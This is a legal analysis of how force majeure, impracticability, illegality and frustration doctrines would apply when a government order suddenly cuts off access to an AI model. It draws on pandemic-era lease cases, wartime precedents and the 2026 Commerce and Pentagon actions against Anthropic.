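The decision is less helpful to an AI supplier than it looks. Lutnick wrote only to Anthropic, about two models, while its other models and all its competitors' models kept running. A customer could fairly argue that this had little in common with a war or a flood. The supplier would reply that the court in Kel Kim's case compared events by whether they interrupt day-to-day operations. The sudden loss of a model does that about as much as a power cut. A court could reasonably choose either comparison, and the choice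 might decide the case.

Phillips also won on timing, although it had announced the postponement on 14 March, two days before the order that made the auction illegal. The gap did not matter to the Second Circuit because the restrictions had been tightening since 7 March and the two-day difference had done JN no real harm. A developer that switched off a model a few hours before a formal order could make the same argument, if the order did follow.

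JN also argued that Phillips should have sold the painting later or in another format. The court disagreed because the contract called for that particular auction and did not require a substitute. On this reasoning, at least in New York, a deployer that had promised "Fable 5" would not owe its customer Opus 4.8 instead. The ruling would not help a deployer that had promised only a working tool.

### When the order closes only part of the business

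Hitz Restaurant Group filed for bankruptcy in Illinois on 24 February 2020 and then paid no rent. Its base rent was $10,561.25 a month. From 9pm on 16 March, the state's governor banned eating and drinking on restaurant premises but encouraged takeaway and delivery. Hitz's lease excused a party for as long as "governmental action" or "orders of government" prevented, delayed or "hindered" its performance, but the same clause excluded lack of money as a ground for force majeure.

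Under Illinois law, a force majeure event excuses a failure to pay only if it is the proximate cause, roughly the direct cause, of that failure. In *In re Hitz Restaurant Group* (2020), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Illinois found that the governor's order was, at least in part, the proximate cause of the restaurant's failure to pay rent.

The landlord argued that Hitz could have sent a cheque because the banks and post offices were still open, which Cassling called specious. He also rejected the argument that Hitz merely lacked money, because the order had stopped it from earning any. If the two parts of the clause conflicted, the specific words about government orders prevailed over the general words about money. Finally, the landlord argued that Hitz could have applied for a government-backed small business loan, but nothing in the clause required a party affected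 by a government order to borrow money.

Hitz still had to pay some rent because the governor's order allowed takeaway. Cassling held that the rent should fall in proportion to the restaurant's reduced ability to earn revenue, but neither side gave him much help calculating the amount. Hitz estimated that the order had made 75% of its floor space, the dining room and bar, unusable, and conceded that it could still have used the kitchen, the other 25%.

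Cassling treated this as an admission that Hitz owed at least a quarter of the rent for April, May and June, or $2,640.31 a month. Hitz also owed all of March's rent, which had fallen due two weeks before the order took effect. The rent totaled $18,482.18, and Hitz owed all of March's fees and taxes and a quarter of those for the later months as well.

Floor space is a crude measure of earning power, since a restaurant's takeaway trade might bring in much more or much less than a quarter of its normal revenue. The figure was also a provisional minimum, set before any hearing on the evidence. But it is sensible to excuse part of the payment when an order covers part of a business, and this approach would suit software because usage records would show fairly exactly what the customer had lost.

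CEC Entertainment, which runs the Chuck E. Cheese chain, similarly asked to reduce or suspend rent at 141 venues in 12 states while it was in bankruptcy. Pandemic rules had closed its arcades, and entertainment brought in about half of a typical venue's revenue. Many landlords settled, but in December 2020 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled against CEC at all six venues still in dispute.

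The court accepted that North Carolina's order was an "unusual" government restriction covered by the force majeure clause in CEC's lease there. But the clause did not apply to the inability to pay "any sum of money due", and other leases had similar exclusions. One California lease went further, with what the parties called an anti-force majeure clause that kept all obligations in force despite acts of God or any other cause beyond a party's control. A customer with an unpaid minimum commitment under OpenAI's standard terms would be in much the same position as CEC.

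A tenant's ability to pay can also defeat the excuse. In the California Court of Appeal's *West Pueblo Partners v. Stone* (2023), Stone Brewing had withheld rent on a brewpub in Napa, where pandemic orders repeatedly closed or restricted indoor dining. Its lease excused a party that was "delayed, interrupted or prevented" from performing by a listed event. Stone admitted that it had the money to pay, and it had made a profit in some months. The court held that the orders would excuse Stone only if they made paying the rent impossible or impracticable, and that making the business less profitable was not enough. Haight Brown & Bonesteel's *California Appeals Court Confirms the COVID-19 Force Majeure Event Did Not Excuse* explains that Stone had chosen not to pay.

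The California Court of Appeal also ruled against a gym tenant in *SVAP III Poway Crossings, LLC v. Fitness International, LLC* (2023), holding that Fitness International owed rent for the months when government orders closed its gym. At another site, the company had also promised to renovate the building. It stopped both the renovation and its rent payments, although the closure orders allowed construction to continue, and it lost again in the same court in *Fitness International v. KB Salt Lake III*. A deployer should expect to remain bound by duties that a shutdown does not affect, such as keeping a client's data secure.

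The California Court of Appeal distinguished Hitz, which Stone had cited, because the tenant there had no realistic ability to pay. That accounts for the different results, but the judges also disagreed about causation. Cassling asked whether the order had cut off the tenant's income, while the California court asked whether it had interfered with the payment itself. Under the California test, the Hitz landlord's argument that post offices were open would be stronger.

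A bank might promise an AI developer $100,000 a month for a year, only for a regulator to forbid it to use the model for credit decisions, which make up three quarters of its use of the model. With Hitz's clause and a judge who agreed with Cassling, the bank might owe $25,000 a month while the ban lasted. With a clause like CEC's, it would owe the full $100,000. It would probably also owe the full amount under the California approach, because a solvent bank could still pay.

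### Orders that forbid and orders that only cost money

In 1978 Northern Indiana Public Service Company (NIPSCO), an electric utility, agreed to buy about 1.5 million tons of coal a year for 20 years from Carbon County Coal in Wyoming. The price started at $24 a ton and had reached $44 by 1985. By then NIPSCO could buy electricity from neighbouring utilities for less than it cost to generate its own from this coal. Indiana's utility regulator told it to look for cheaper power, and NIPSCO could no longer expect to recover the cost of the coal from its customers. It stopped taking deliveries and asked a court to excuse it from the contract.

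The contract in *Northern Indiana Public Service Co. v. Carbon County Coal Co.* (1986) had a broad force majeure clause that allowed Northern Indiana to refuse coal when orders of a civil authority "wholly or partly" prevented it from using the coal. A jury nevertheless awarded Carbon County $181 million, and the mine, which had no other customer, closed. Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, upheld the award and added that the trial judge need not have put the force majeure question to the jury.

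Posner reasoned that the regulator had only prevented NIPSCO from making its customers pay for a bad forecast, not from burning the coal. A fixed-price contract puts the risk of falling prices on the buyer, and a force majeure clause that excused the buyer when prices fell would undo that allocation. He contrasted the regulator's order with an order to close a plant because of a safety or pollution hazard, which would have been "a true case of force majeure".

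That remark about safety was not necessary to the decision, so later courts do not have to follow it, but it is encouraging for anyone who has to stop using an AI system because a regulator considers it dangerous. NIPSCO was the buyer, and Posner thought a safety closure would have excused it because its clause covered orders that prevented it from using the coal. Most buyers' clauses are less generous, but a deployer negotiating a minimum commitment could ask for the same protection against orders that forbid it to use the model.

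Regulated companies have faced large verdicts after trying to leave long contracts. In *Northern Illinois Gas Company v. Energy Cooperative, Inc.*, which Cassling cited for his rule on causation, a jury awarded Energy Cooperative $305.5 million after a gas utility stopped performing a long-term supply contract.

An AI supplier would face a problem like NIPSCO's if a rule made its service expensive without forbidding it. Suppose a deployer charges $10 to review a contract and spends $4 doing so. A regulator then requires a human to check every result, which raises the cost to $20. The deployer now loses $10 on each review, but it can still do the work, so a clause that covers only orders that "prevent" performance would not excuse it. Anthropic would have more protection because its suspension clause also covers a material rise in costs.

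The June order plainly prevented Anthropic from serving foreigners, but the obstacle to serving Americans was the lack of a nationality check. If Anthropic had to rely on force majeure, it would matter a great deal whether that made serving Americans impossible or merely costly.

### Why suppliers do better than buyers

Suppliers tend to do better than buyers under force majeure clauses because a government can easily forbid an auction or access to a model but seldom forbids payment. Drafters widen the gap by excluding payment obligations from the clause. LexisNexis' *The Courts Have Spoken*, a review of pandemic rulings, describes a lease under which both the pandemic and the government shutdowns counted as force majeure events, but the tenant still owed rent because the lease required it. Posner also offered an economic reason, that a seller would rarely agree to bear the risk of the buyer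 running out of money.

The evidence on suppliers is thinner than the evidence on buyers. Phillips's victory is a good precedent, but it came from a federal court interpreting New York law, in a dispute that arose while the whole state was shutting down. A clause that lists government action should make a supplier's case considerably easier, as it did for Hitz. In that case, Judge Cassling readily found that the governor's order was "governmental action".

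Most of the buyers who lost were tenants, which limits how far their cases apply to AI. Their landlords had met their obligations by handing over the building, whereas Anthropic stopped supplying the model in June. A customer that pays by use needs no excuse, because it owes nothing for days when it cannot use the service. The rule that buyers must pay would hurt a customer that had promised a minimum payment whatever happened. It would also hurt a customer that the government bars from using a model the developer can still supply, as the Pentagon did to its contractors in February 2026. Such a customer would usually have to rely on frustration of purpose, a separate doctrine.

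### Three wordings and a 19-day suspension

The same outage can lead to opposite results under different force majeure clauses. Suppose a deployer sells a contract-review tool built on Fable 5 and has also promised one client a finished audit by 26 June. The model is unavailable for 19 days, from the evening of 12 June until 1 July. The deployer has no suspension clause, and its force majeure clause covers only "government action", only "change in law" or only "events beyond reasonable control".

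Lutnick's letter fits the phrase "government action" well. The phrase does not require the action to be lawful, so the doubts about his authority under the export rules would matter less. The letter was not addressed to the deployer, but the deployer would argue that the clause requires only that government action caused its failure, whomever the action targeted. The client would cite Kel Kim's case and ask for a narrow reading. Tokmakov's wording about suppliers would settle the point in the deployer's favour.

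Even then, the deployer would have to show that it could not do the job with another model. If it succeeded, the excuse would probably last only as long as the outage. Some of CEC's leases extended deadlines day for day, and a similar clause would move the audit from 26 June to 15 July, when the client might no longer have any use for it.

**"Change in law"** is a worse fit. Congress had passed no new statute, and Commerce had issued no new rule for AI models in general. Lutnick had told one company that existing export rules now required it to get a licence. A deployer could argue that a binding new requirement changes the law for whoever has to obey it, and it would have a good chance if the contract defined "law" to include orders and directives. Without such a definition, a New York court following the Kel Kim approach might well find that the clause did not cover the event. Doubts about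 Lutnick's authority would also weaken the deployer's argument, since an official who exceeds his powers has arguably not changed the law.

The phrase "change in law" fits an industry-wide ban much better, and clearly covers one such as the EU's prohibition on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content. But the months of warning would make it harder for a supplier to explain why it was still promising the banned service when the prohibition took effect.

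**"Events beyond reasonable control"** is the broadest wording and the most open to dispute. Anthropic's own clause uses it without listing examples that a New York court could use to narrow it, so an order from the Commerce Secretary seems to qualify easily. The dispute would then be over whether Anthropic could have avoided the order.

The deployer had no part in Anthropic's dealings with the government, but its control over its own supply would be in question. Alston & Bird describe a 2015 federal appeals decision about a seller that promised to deliver paper without first securing an assurance from its intended supplier. The court held the seller to its promise even though the contract excused non-delivery "arising from any event beyond its reasonable control". A deployer on Anthropic's standard terms has no such assurance either. If it still promised its own client an uninterrupted tool,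 the client could argue that the deployer controlled whether to make that promise and whether to keep a second model ready.

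## When the contract is silent: impracticability and supervening illegality

Some deployers' contracts have no clause that covers a government shutdown order. A start-up may have sold its contract-review tool on a two-page order form with no force majeure clause, or copied a clause that lists only storms and strikes. If a government then orders the model behind the tool switched off, the start-up has to rely on the default rules of excuse.

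According to *Contractual Excuse* (2025), a law review article, courts rarely excused a party because of COVID-19 restrictions, and when they did, they relied on a force majeure clause rather than these default rules. But an order that makes a business less profitable is a weaker excuse than one that makes the promised act illegal. A restaurant under a closure order could still lawfully pay its rent, whereas under Lutnick's letter Anthropic could not lawfully give a French company access to Fable 5 without a licence.

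### The American default rules

American lawyers usually start with the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of judge-made law. It does not bind courts, but they often cite it. Section 261 discharges a party's duty if an event after signing makes performance impracticable, the party was not at fault, and both sides had made the contract on the basic assumption that the event would not happen. The duty is not discharged if the contract's language or the circumstances indicate otherwise.

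The basic assumption is usually the hardest part to prove, but section 264 makes it much easier for a party under a government order. If complying with a "domestic or foreign governmental regulation or order" makes performance impracticable, the order automatically counts as an event that the parties had assumed would not occur (quoted in full in McIntyre, 2020). The party must still be free of fault, and the exception for contrary language or circumstances still applies.

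For sales of goods, most states have enacted section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC). Under New York's version, on the State Senate's *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions* page, a seller that fails to deliver has not breached the contract if delivery became impracticable because of either an event whose non-occurrence was a basic assumption of the contract or good-faith compliance with a government order, "whether or not it later proves to be invalid". The seller must notify the buyer promptly and, if it can still supply some of the goods, share them fairly among its customers. A seller can give up the excuse by assuming "a greater obligation".

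Section 2-615 is part of Article 2 of the UCC, which covers goods, meaning movable things. Access to a model probably doesn't qualify. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer gets "permission to use the Services" and never receives a copy of the model. Courts have treated software on a disk as goods, and in mixed contracts they tend to ask whether the goods or the services predominate. An API contract looks like a contract for services under either approach. A court could still apply section 2-615 by analogy, but relying on that when signing a contract would be unwise.

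The doubt also matters to customers because the UCC gives a buyer a right to terminate. Crowell & Moring's *Business Disruption in a Pandemic* (2020) explains that a buyer told of a material or indefinite delay may terminate the undelivered part of the contract or agree to take whatever quantity is available. If it does neither within a reasonable time, at most 30 days, the contract lapses for the affected deliveries. A notice on 13 June that Fable 5 was off "until further notice" would have described an indefinite delay. With this right, a customer could have ended its contract and safely signed with a rival.

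Without the UCC, that customer would have had to predict how a court would apply section 269 of the Restatement, on temporary obstacles. Seyfarth's *Reemergence of the Doctrine of Temporary Impracticality or Frustration Under Section 269* (2020) pointed businesses to that section early in the pandemic. Under section 269, a temporary obstacle discharges the duty to perform only if it makes later performance materially more burdensome. A 19-day gap in a one-year subscription would almost certainly not do that.

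### Invalid orders and laws that protect compliance

A supplier has to obey or defy an order such as Lutnick's long before any court can decide whether the order is lawful. Officials sometimes lose such cases, as when a court ruled against the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

UCC section 2-615 protects a seller that obeyed an invalid order in good faith. The official comment to section 264 of the Restatement is similar, but adds that the party should have made reasonable efforts, where appropriate, to avoid the order's application. If the UCC doesn't cover model access, an AI supplier would have to rely on the Restatement comment and on cases such as the Second Circuit's *Organizacion JD Ltda. v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1994).

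In 1990 the government seized more than $12 million in electronic transfers that it suspected were drug money. A jury later found that the sums claimed by two of the intended recipients were not drug proceeds. Those two companies sued the banks for failing to forward the money. The Second Circuit held that the banks could not owe damages because the seizure orders had made any contract impossible to perform.

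This helps an AI supplier but doesn't quite settle the question. The same court had already upheld the seizures as constitutional, so the banks had obeyed a lawful order that turned out to cover the wrong money. A supplier that obeyed an official with no power to give the order would be asking a court to extend the rule. The court also quoted an earlier decision that denies the excuse to a party that caused the order or failed to prevent it.

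Sometimes a legislature removes the doubt by barring damages claims against anyone who obeys. A federal law on stored electronic records gave the banks that protection against another of the companies' claims, because it made good-faith reliance on a court order a complete defence. New York's War Immunity Act, passed during the Second World War and quoted in the Second Circuit's *Smith v. Town of Orangetown* (1945), went much further. It protected individuals and corporations, as well as public bodies, that complied in good faith with laws and official orders.

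The Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private production for national defence, could also protect an AI developer. Under section 707, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act or failure to act that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If the president used the Act to give federal agencies priority access to a developer's computing capacity, commercial customers who lost service could not recover damages from the developer. A deployer might argue that "indirectly" also covers its own failure to perform, since that failure resulted from the developer's compliance.

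The other is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. Complying with an instruction issued under IEEPA discharges the obligation it affects, and nobody is liable for what they do or fail to do in good-faith reliance on the Act.

Lutnick relied on the export rules, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which now authorises them, appears to contain no such protection. For most of the two decades before 2018, the old export statute had expired and presidents kept the rules in force under IEEPA, so an exporter that obeyed them could invoke IEEPA's protection. In June 2026, therefore, Anthropic probably had to rely on its contracts and the default rules. If the same letter had rested on IEEPA, its customers would almost certainly have had no claim for damages, whatever their contracts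 said.

### The reservoir at Littleton

In July 1914 the Metropolitan Water Board hired the contractors Dick, Kerr to build reservoirs at Littleton, west of London, within six years for about £674,000. War broke out days later, but work continued until 21 February 1916, when the Minister of Munitions ordered the contractors to stop so that their workers and machinery could be used to make munitions. The government had much of the plant removed and sold.

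The Board sued for a declaration that the contract was still in force. It relied on condition 32, which let its engineer extend the deadline for delays caused by "difficulties, impediments, obstructions" and similar trouble, "whatsoever and howsoever occasioned". The trial judge agreed that this covered the Minister's order. Contractors' concern about his ruling reached Parliament. In August 1916 an MP asked the Prime Minister whether he would legislate for firms affected by wartime orders, and the Prime Minister replied that this was under consideration (Hansard, 1916).

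The contractors won on appeal and again in the House of Lords in *Metropolitan Water Board v Dick, Kerr and Company, Limited* (1918). The Lord Chancellor, Lord Finlay, held that condition 32 did not cover an interruption that "vitally and fundamentally changes the conditions of the contract". By then the ban had lasted most of two years and looked likely to last as long as the war. Lord Atkinson noted that the powers the Minister used did not exist when the parties signed. Lord Dunedin thought no contractor would have accepted a clause that let the Board sell off the contractor's plant, stop the work for years and then demand that the contractor buy new plant and start again.

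A year earlier the Lords had reached the opposite result in a case about a tanker that the government had requisitioned during a five-year charter. That contract expressly dealt with "restraint of princes", an old shipping phrase for government interference. The charterers were also content to keep paying, so, as Lord Dunedin later put it, nobody was hurt by keeping the charter in force.

A clause that extends deadlines for any delay beyond a supplier's control would therefore not necessarily tie a customer to a model banned for years, at least in English law. For short shutdowns, English law is less convenient than American law. EM Law (2026), a British firm, warns that the English doctrine, called frustration, usually ends a contract automatically and provides no period of suspension. A deployer with hundreds of annual subscriptions would not want them all to have ended on 12 June. They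 probably would not have, since a 19-day interruption is far less serious than the one at Littleton, but the deployer would then need another defence to a claim for those 19 days.

### Can a California developer promise to pay?

Lord Parmoor, the fourth judge in the reservoir case, said that if the parties provide for a legal stoppage "by apt words", the court must enforce what they agreed unless it is contrary to public policy. California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with customers outside Europe, may give parties less freedom.

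Section 1511 of California's Civil Code excuses a party to the extent that "operation of law" prevents or delays its performance, even if the parties agreed that this would not be an excuse. The only variation the paragraph mentions is that the parties may require whoever claims the excuse to give reasonable written notice. The next paragraph, which covers irresistible natural causes and public enemies, lets the parties agree otherwise. So a developer can promise to pay damages if an earthquake destroys its data centre, but it seems unable to make the same promise about a government order.

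Suppose a bank persuades a developer to accept liability for any outage, "including one caused by government order". The government then bans the model, and the bank sues for $5 million in lost business. On a plain reading of section 1511, the ban excuses the developer despite that clause, so the developer owes nothing.

The bank's lawyers could try to draft around this with Tokmakov's service continuity clause, which promises a function instead of a named model. The clause is more valuable in California than it first looks, because section 1511 would not apply unless the order covered every model that could perform that function.

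They could also ask for a fixed payment, say $50,000 for each week the model is unavailable for any reason. The law would have stopped the developer from supplying the model, but not from paying money. California's appeal court reasoned similarly when it held that orders closing a gym did not excuse the tenant from paying rent. The developer would reply that the payment is just damages, and that section 1511 would mean little if parties could avoid it by calling damages something else.

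A court would probably look at what the payment is for. A refund of prepaid fees, or a right to leave after ten days, doesn't make the developer liable for obeying the law, so it should be enforceable. A weekly payment that the bank paid a higher price to get resembles insurance and has a reasonable chance of being enforced. A sum designed to cover all the bank's lost profits is close to what the section forbids. Under California law, a developer can take on some of the cost of a compelled stoppage, but a customer can't count on a court enforcing a clause that promises full damages.

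### An American order and an Irish contract

European customers contract with Anthropic Ireland, Limited, under Irish law. The June order came from the US government and was aimed at foreigners, so it affected these customers most directly. Anthropic would rely on the suspension clause in its standard terms, which applies when "applicable law" prohibits supply. A customer could object that American law does not govern the contract. But clause M.8 forbids customers to pass on access where it is prohibited "under U.S. or other applicable international law", which suggests that the parties counted American law as applicable.

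If a negotiated contract had no suspension clause, the leading authority would be *Ralli Bros v Compañia Naviera Sota y Aznar*, a 1920 English Court of Appeal decision that Irish courts would treat as persuasive. English merchants had chartered a Spanish ship to carry jute from Calcutta to Barcelona, with part of the freight payable on arrival. Spain then capped the freight on jute well below the agreed rate. Although English law governed the contract, the court refused to make the merchants pay the excess, because paying it in Spain would have broken Spanish law.

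Whether illegality excuses performance depends on where the contract requires it. A foreign law that only binds one of the parties at home is not enough. A Libyan state bank held about $131 million in an account at the London branch of Bankers Trust, an American bank. After President Reagan froze Libyan assets in January 1986, Bankers Trust refused to pay out the money because American law forbade the payment. In *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v Bankers Trust* (1989), an English judge ordered Bankers Trust to pay, because English law governed the account and the bank could perform in London, where paying was legal.

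The place of performance is hard to identify for an AI service. A customer in Munich sends a request, a data centre somewhere runs the model, and the answer appears in Munich. If the contract requires the developer to run the model in the United States, *Ralli* helps the developer. If it promises processing within the EU, which some European customers require for data protection reasons, the customer can argue that the developer is in the same position as Bankers Trust. The place of performance also matters under EU law. Article 9 of the Rome I Regulation allows an Irish court to give effect to a foreign prohibition if it makes performance unlawful in the country where performance is due.

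Anthropic Ireland could also argue that performance had become impossible. Its American parent makes the models and was bound by the order whatever law governed the subsidiary's contracts. If the parent cut off supply, the subsidiary had nothing to sell. For a shutdown of 19 days, this argument would fail unless the customer had needed the model during that time. A supplier whose contract was governed by American law could avoid most of these difficulties, because section 264 treats foreign and domestic orders alike.

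### Spent fuel at Turkey Point

The June order restricted deployers only by forbidding some of them to use or pass on the two models. Most lost a supplier. The best American precedent for deployers who lost a supplier concerns nuclear waste.

In 1966 Westinghouse agreed to build a nuclear plant for Florida Power & Light at Turkey Point, and later agreed to build a second. Florida had the option to make Westinghouse remove the spent fuel from the first ten years of operation and "dispose of it as Westinghouse sees fit". Florida exercised this option in the early 1970s. When the parties signed, the industry expected to reprocess spent fuel, extracting uranium and plutonium for reuse, and since 1957 the government had promised to reprocess it if no private plant would do so at a reasonable price.

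Environmental objections then stalled licences for reprocessing plants, the government dropped its promise, and in 1977 President Carter suspended commercial reprocessing indefinitely. Nobody had built storage sites for the fuel either. When Florida asked Westinghouse in 1975 to collect the fuel, Westinghouse had nowhere to take it, and Florida sued.

The trial judge issued three inconsistent opinions over more than three years and finally made Westinghouse pay for permanent storage. In *Florida Power & Light Company v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation* (1987), the Fourth Circuit held that Westinghouse was excused. The parties had assumed reprocessing in every document from the negotiations and had built its expected value into the price, although the contract did not specify it and no order had ever barred Westinghouse from collecting the fuel. The court also rejected the criticism that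 Westinghouse had not tried hard enough. Westinghouse had held a letter of intent with a reprocessing company since 1970 and had repeatedly tried to turn it into a contract.

A deployer that promised "a contract-review tool" without naming a model could use this reasoning by showing that both sides had assumed the tool would run on Fable 5, perhaps because the client had tested that version and the price reflected its running costs.

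The next question would be whether the deployer had a usable alternative. In two earlier cases, shipowners sought extra payment after a war closed the Suez Canal and forced them around the Cape of Good Hope. They lost because the Cape was a well-known route and added only 16% to the cost in one case and less than a third in the other. Westinghouse, by contrast, had no usable alternative. Even if the government eventually opened a storage site, paying for it would have turned an expected profit of $18 million to $20 million into a loss of more than $80 million.

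In June 2026, Opus 4.8 and rival models were available as alternatives, as the route around the Cape had been for the shipowners. A deployer that could have switched for a few thousand dollars seems much closer to the shipowners' position than to Westinghouse's. A deployer whose client had bought a capability that only Fable 5 offered would have a better case for being excused.

### If everyone knew it could happen

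The trial judge had also held that regulatory trouble was foreseeable in 1965, so Westinghouse must have accepted the risk. The Fourth Circuit disagreed because it found no credible evidence of that in the record. It left the reasoning itself alone, and a customer whose supplier signed after June 2026 could use it with much better facts:

1. The default rules excuse a party only if the contract rested on a basic assumption that the event would not happen.
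2. Parties do not assume that an event will not happen if they both know that it easily might.
3. Since June 2026, everyone who buys or sells AI services has known that a government can take a model away within hours.
4. A supplier that knows this can protect itself with one sentence in the contract. If it leaves the sentence out, it has taken the risk.

*Contractual Excuse* supports the fourth step. It argues that giving no excuse is probably the most efficient default and keeps down the cost of bargaining for a different rule. McIntyre's summary supports the second step, because it describes section 264 as applying when the parties had little or no reason to expect a change in the law.

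The first step is weak because section 264 supplies the basic assumption for a party that has to comply with an order. Under the UCC, a seller of goods that obeys an order likewise need not prove any assumption. If foreseeability defeated these rules, they would protect almost nobody, since governments have always issued orders. *Indirect Governmental Prevention of Performance*, a student note in a Washington University law journal, opens by stating that every contract drafter must contemplate interference by official order. If contemplating interference meant accepting the risk, section 264 would never apply. A developer that receives an order directly should therefore keep its excuse unless its contract or conduct shows that it agreed to give it up.

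Deployers are more vulnerable. The note discusses an Alaskan developer that missed its construction deadlines and blamed a federal injunction that barred the Interior Secretary from issuing a permit for another project. The injunction was not addressed to the developer, just as Lutnick's letter was not addressed to the firms that had built on Fable 5. A party in that position may have to rely on the general rule in section 261, under which it must itself prove the basic assumption.

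The deployer can still argue that a foreseeable risk is not necessarily one the contract allocated. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., made this point in 1966 in *Transatlantic Financing v. United States*, the Suez case with the 16% increase. Parties may see a risk and leave it out of the contract because they cannot agree on it, or because it seems too unlikely to be worth the lawyers' time. The customer also knew about the events of June 2026 and could have asked for a guarantee. If the deployer charged the same price as competitors whose contracts had a suspension clause, the customer was probably not paying it to carry the risk.

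These are fair points, but they would probably not excuse a deployer that signed in late 2026 without a suspension clause or a second model. The deployer wrote the contract, it could have copied the suspension clause in any major developer's terms, and the event had happened in public a few months earlier. A deployer that signed in 2024 has a much better argument that nobody was thinking about the risk.

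The date of signing could also matter because section 261 covers only events that occur after the parties make the contract. A deployer that promised Fable 5 on 20 June 2026 could not call the 12 June order a supervening event. Many software subscriptions also renew every year. If a court treats each renewal as a new contract, a deployer that signed in 2024 and let its subscriptions renew in autumn 2026 has made its promise again, knowing about the June order.

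## When the order binds the buyer: frustration of purpose

Unlike the June order, the Pentagon's restrictions of early 2026 left Anthropic free to supply Claude. But a contractor that had paid for a year's access to Claude for military work could no longer use it for that purpose.

Impracticability rarely helps a buyer bound by a shutdown order, because the buyer can still pay. Its objection is that it would be paying for nothing, which courts consider under a separate doctrine, frustration of purpose, and seldom accept.

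### The test and the coronation flat

Section 265 of the Restatement discharges a party's remaining duties if an event after signing substantially frustrates its principal purpose in making the contract. The conditions about fault, basic assumptions and the contract's own allocation of risk are the same as for impracticability.

Under the official comment, a purpose is "principal" only if it is so completely the basis of the contract that, as both parties understood, the deal would make little sense without it. Losing money does not by itself excuse a party. In one of the Restatement's examples, new traffic rules reduce a leased petrol station's trade so much that the tenant can run it only at a substantial loss, but the tenant still owes the rent.

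A buyer also has more to prove than a supplier. Under Section 264, the absence of the order counts as a basic assumption of the contract only for a party whose own performance the order makes impracticable, so a buyer that can still pay has to prove that assumption.

The rule goes back to *Krell v. Henry* (1903), a case about the coronation of Edward VII. C.S. Henry agreed to pay £75 to use a flat on Pall Mall, London, on 26 and 27 June 1902 so that he could watch the coronation processions, and he paid £25 in advance. The King fell seriously ill, the processions did not take place, and the flat's owner, Paul Krell, sued for the other £50. The Court of Appeal held that Henry did not owe it. The wording of his promise to pay was unconditional, but the parties had not made it with such an event in mind.

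Lord Justice Vaughan Williams contrasted Henry with a man who hires a cab to take him to Epsom on Derby Day. If the race is called off, the man must still pay, because any other cab would have done as well. In a second coronation case that year, *Herne Bay Steam Boat v. Hutton*, the same court made Hutton pay for a pleasure boat he had hired, although the King's naval review had been cancelled. He had also planned to cruise round the fleet, which was still there.

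### A car showroom in 1942 and a café in 2020

In August 1941 a car dealer named Murphy leased premises on Wilshire Boulevard in Beverly Hills for five years. The lease allowed him only to sell and service new cars, sell petrol and occasionally sell a used car. On 1 January 1942, weeks after the United States entered the war, the federal government halted sales of new cars. Later that month it allowed sales to buyers with military or other priority. The landlords offered to lower the rent and waived the limits on use and subletting, but Murphy left in March.

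In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), the California Supreme Court held Murphy to his lease. Justice Roger Traynor wrote that a party pleading frustration must prove that the event was not reasonably foreseeable and that the value of what it was to receive had been "totally or nearly totally destroyed". Murphy failed on both. When he signed, the president had already had the power to divert materials to defence for more than a year, and the public was rushing to buy cars because it expected shortages. After the government restricted new car sales, Murphy could still service cars, sell petrol and sell new cars to priority buyers, and the landlords' waiver let him use the premises for almost anything else.

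That same year, another California court decided a wartime case the other way. In *20th Century Lites v. Goodman*, it released a drive-in restaurant from its lease of neon signs after the government banned lighting them at night. The restaurant could still have lit them during the day, but it was paying mainly to have them lit at night.

In the Boston case, Caffé Nero had a 15-year lease on Newbury Street. It could use the space only as a café with a sit-down menu, though it could also sell that food to take away. The governor of Massachusetts banned indoor dining for about three months in spring 2020 because of the pandemic, and Caffé Nero stopped paying rent. In *UMNV 205-207 Newbury v. Caffé Nero Americas* (2021), a Massachusetts trial judge, Kenneth Salinger, held that the company owed no rent for the period of the ban.

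The landlord relied on the lease's force majeure clause, which covered government orders but did not excuse the payment of money. Salinger reasoned that the clause dealt with a party that could not perform, and did not address the risk that a party like Caffé Nero could perform but would lose its reason for doing so. Two months earlier, the Texas bankruptcy court in the Chuck E. Cheese case had taken the opposite view, treating force majeure clauses as having displaced frustration altogether. OpenAI's standard terms also exclude payment from the force majeure clause, so a customer could argue frustration under Salinger's reasoning but not under the Texas court's.

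Murphy differs from Caffé Nero in three ways. The car dealer's landlords lifted the restrictions in his lease, while the café's lease still confined it to a sit-down business that the governor had closed. The dealer signed when people were already talking about rationing, but nobody signing the café's lease was thinking about a pandemic. The dealer wanted to end a lease with more than four years left, while the café wanted only to be excused from about three months' rent.

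Even so, the two decisions are hard to reconcile fully. Takeaway coffee was still legal, as car repairs were in *Lloyd*, and the three-month ban was a small part of a 15-year lease. A judge applying Traynor's test to the whole lease would probably have made Caffé Nero pay. Salinger in effect asked what the premises were worth during the ban. The choice between those periods could decide an AI customer's case. The Massachusetts trial decision binds no other court, while *Lloyd* is binding in California, whose law governs Anthropic's standard contracts outside Europe.

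### What the Pentagon forbade

The dispute began when the Pentagon sought contract terms letting it use Claude "for all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* quotes a ruling in which Judge Rita Lin observed that, read literally, Hegseth's post would bar a company from being a defence contractor if its customer service chatbot ran on Claude.

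The formal designation that followed on 3 March was much narrower and rested on two statutes. Under the first, section 3252, it excluded Anthropic as a contractor or subcontractor from purchases for national security systems. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said in court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and that section 3252 did not stop a contractor with a general licence from using Claude to write software even for a national security system.

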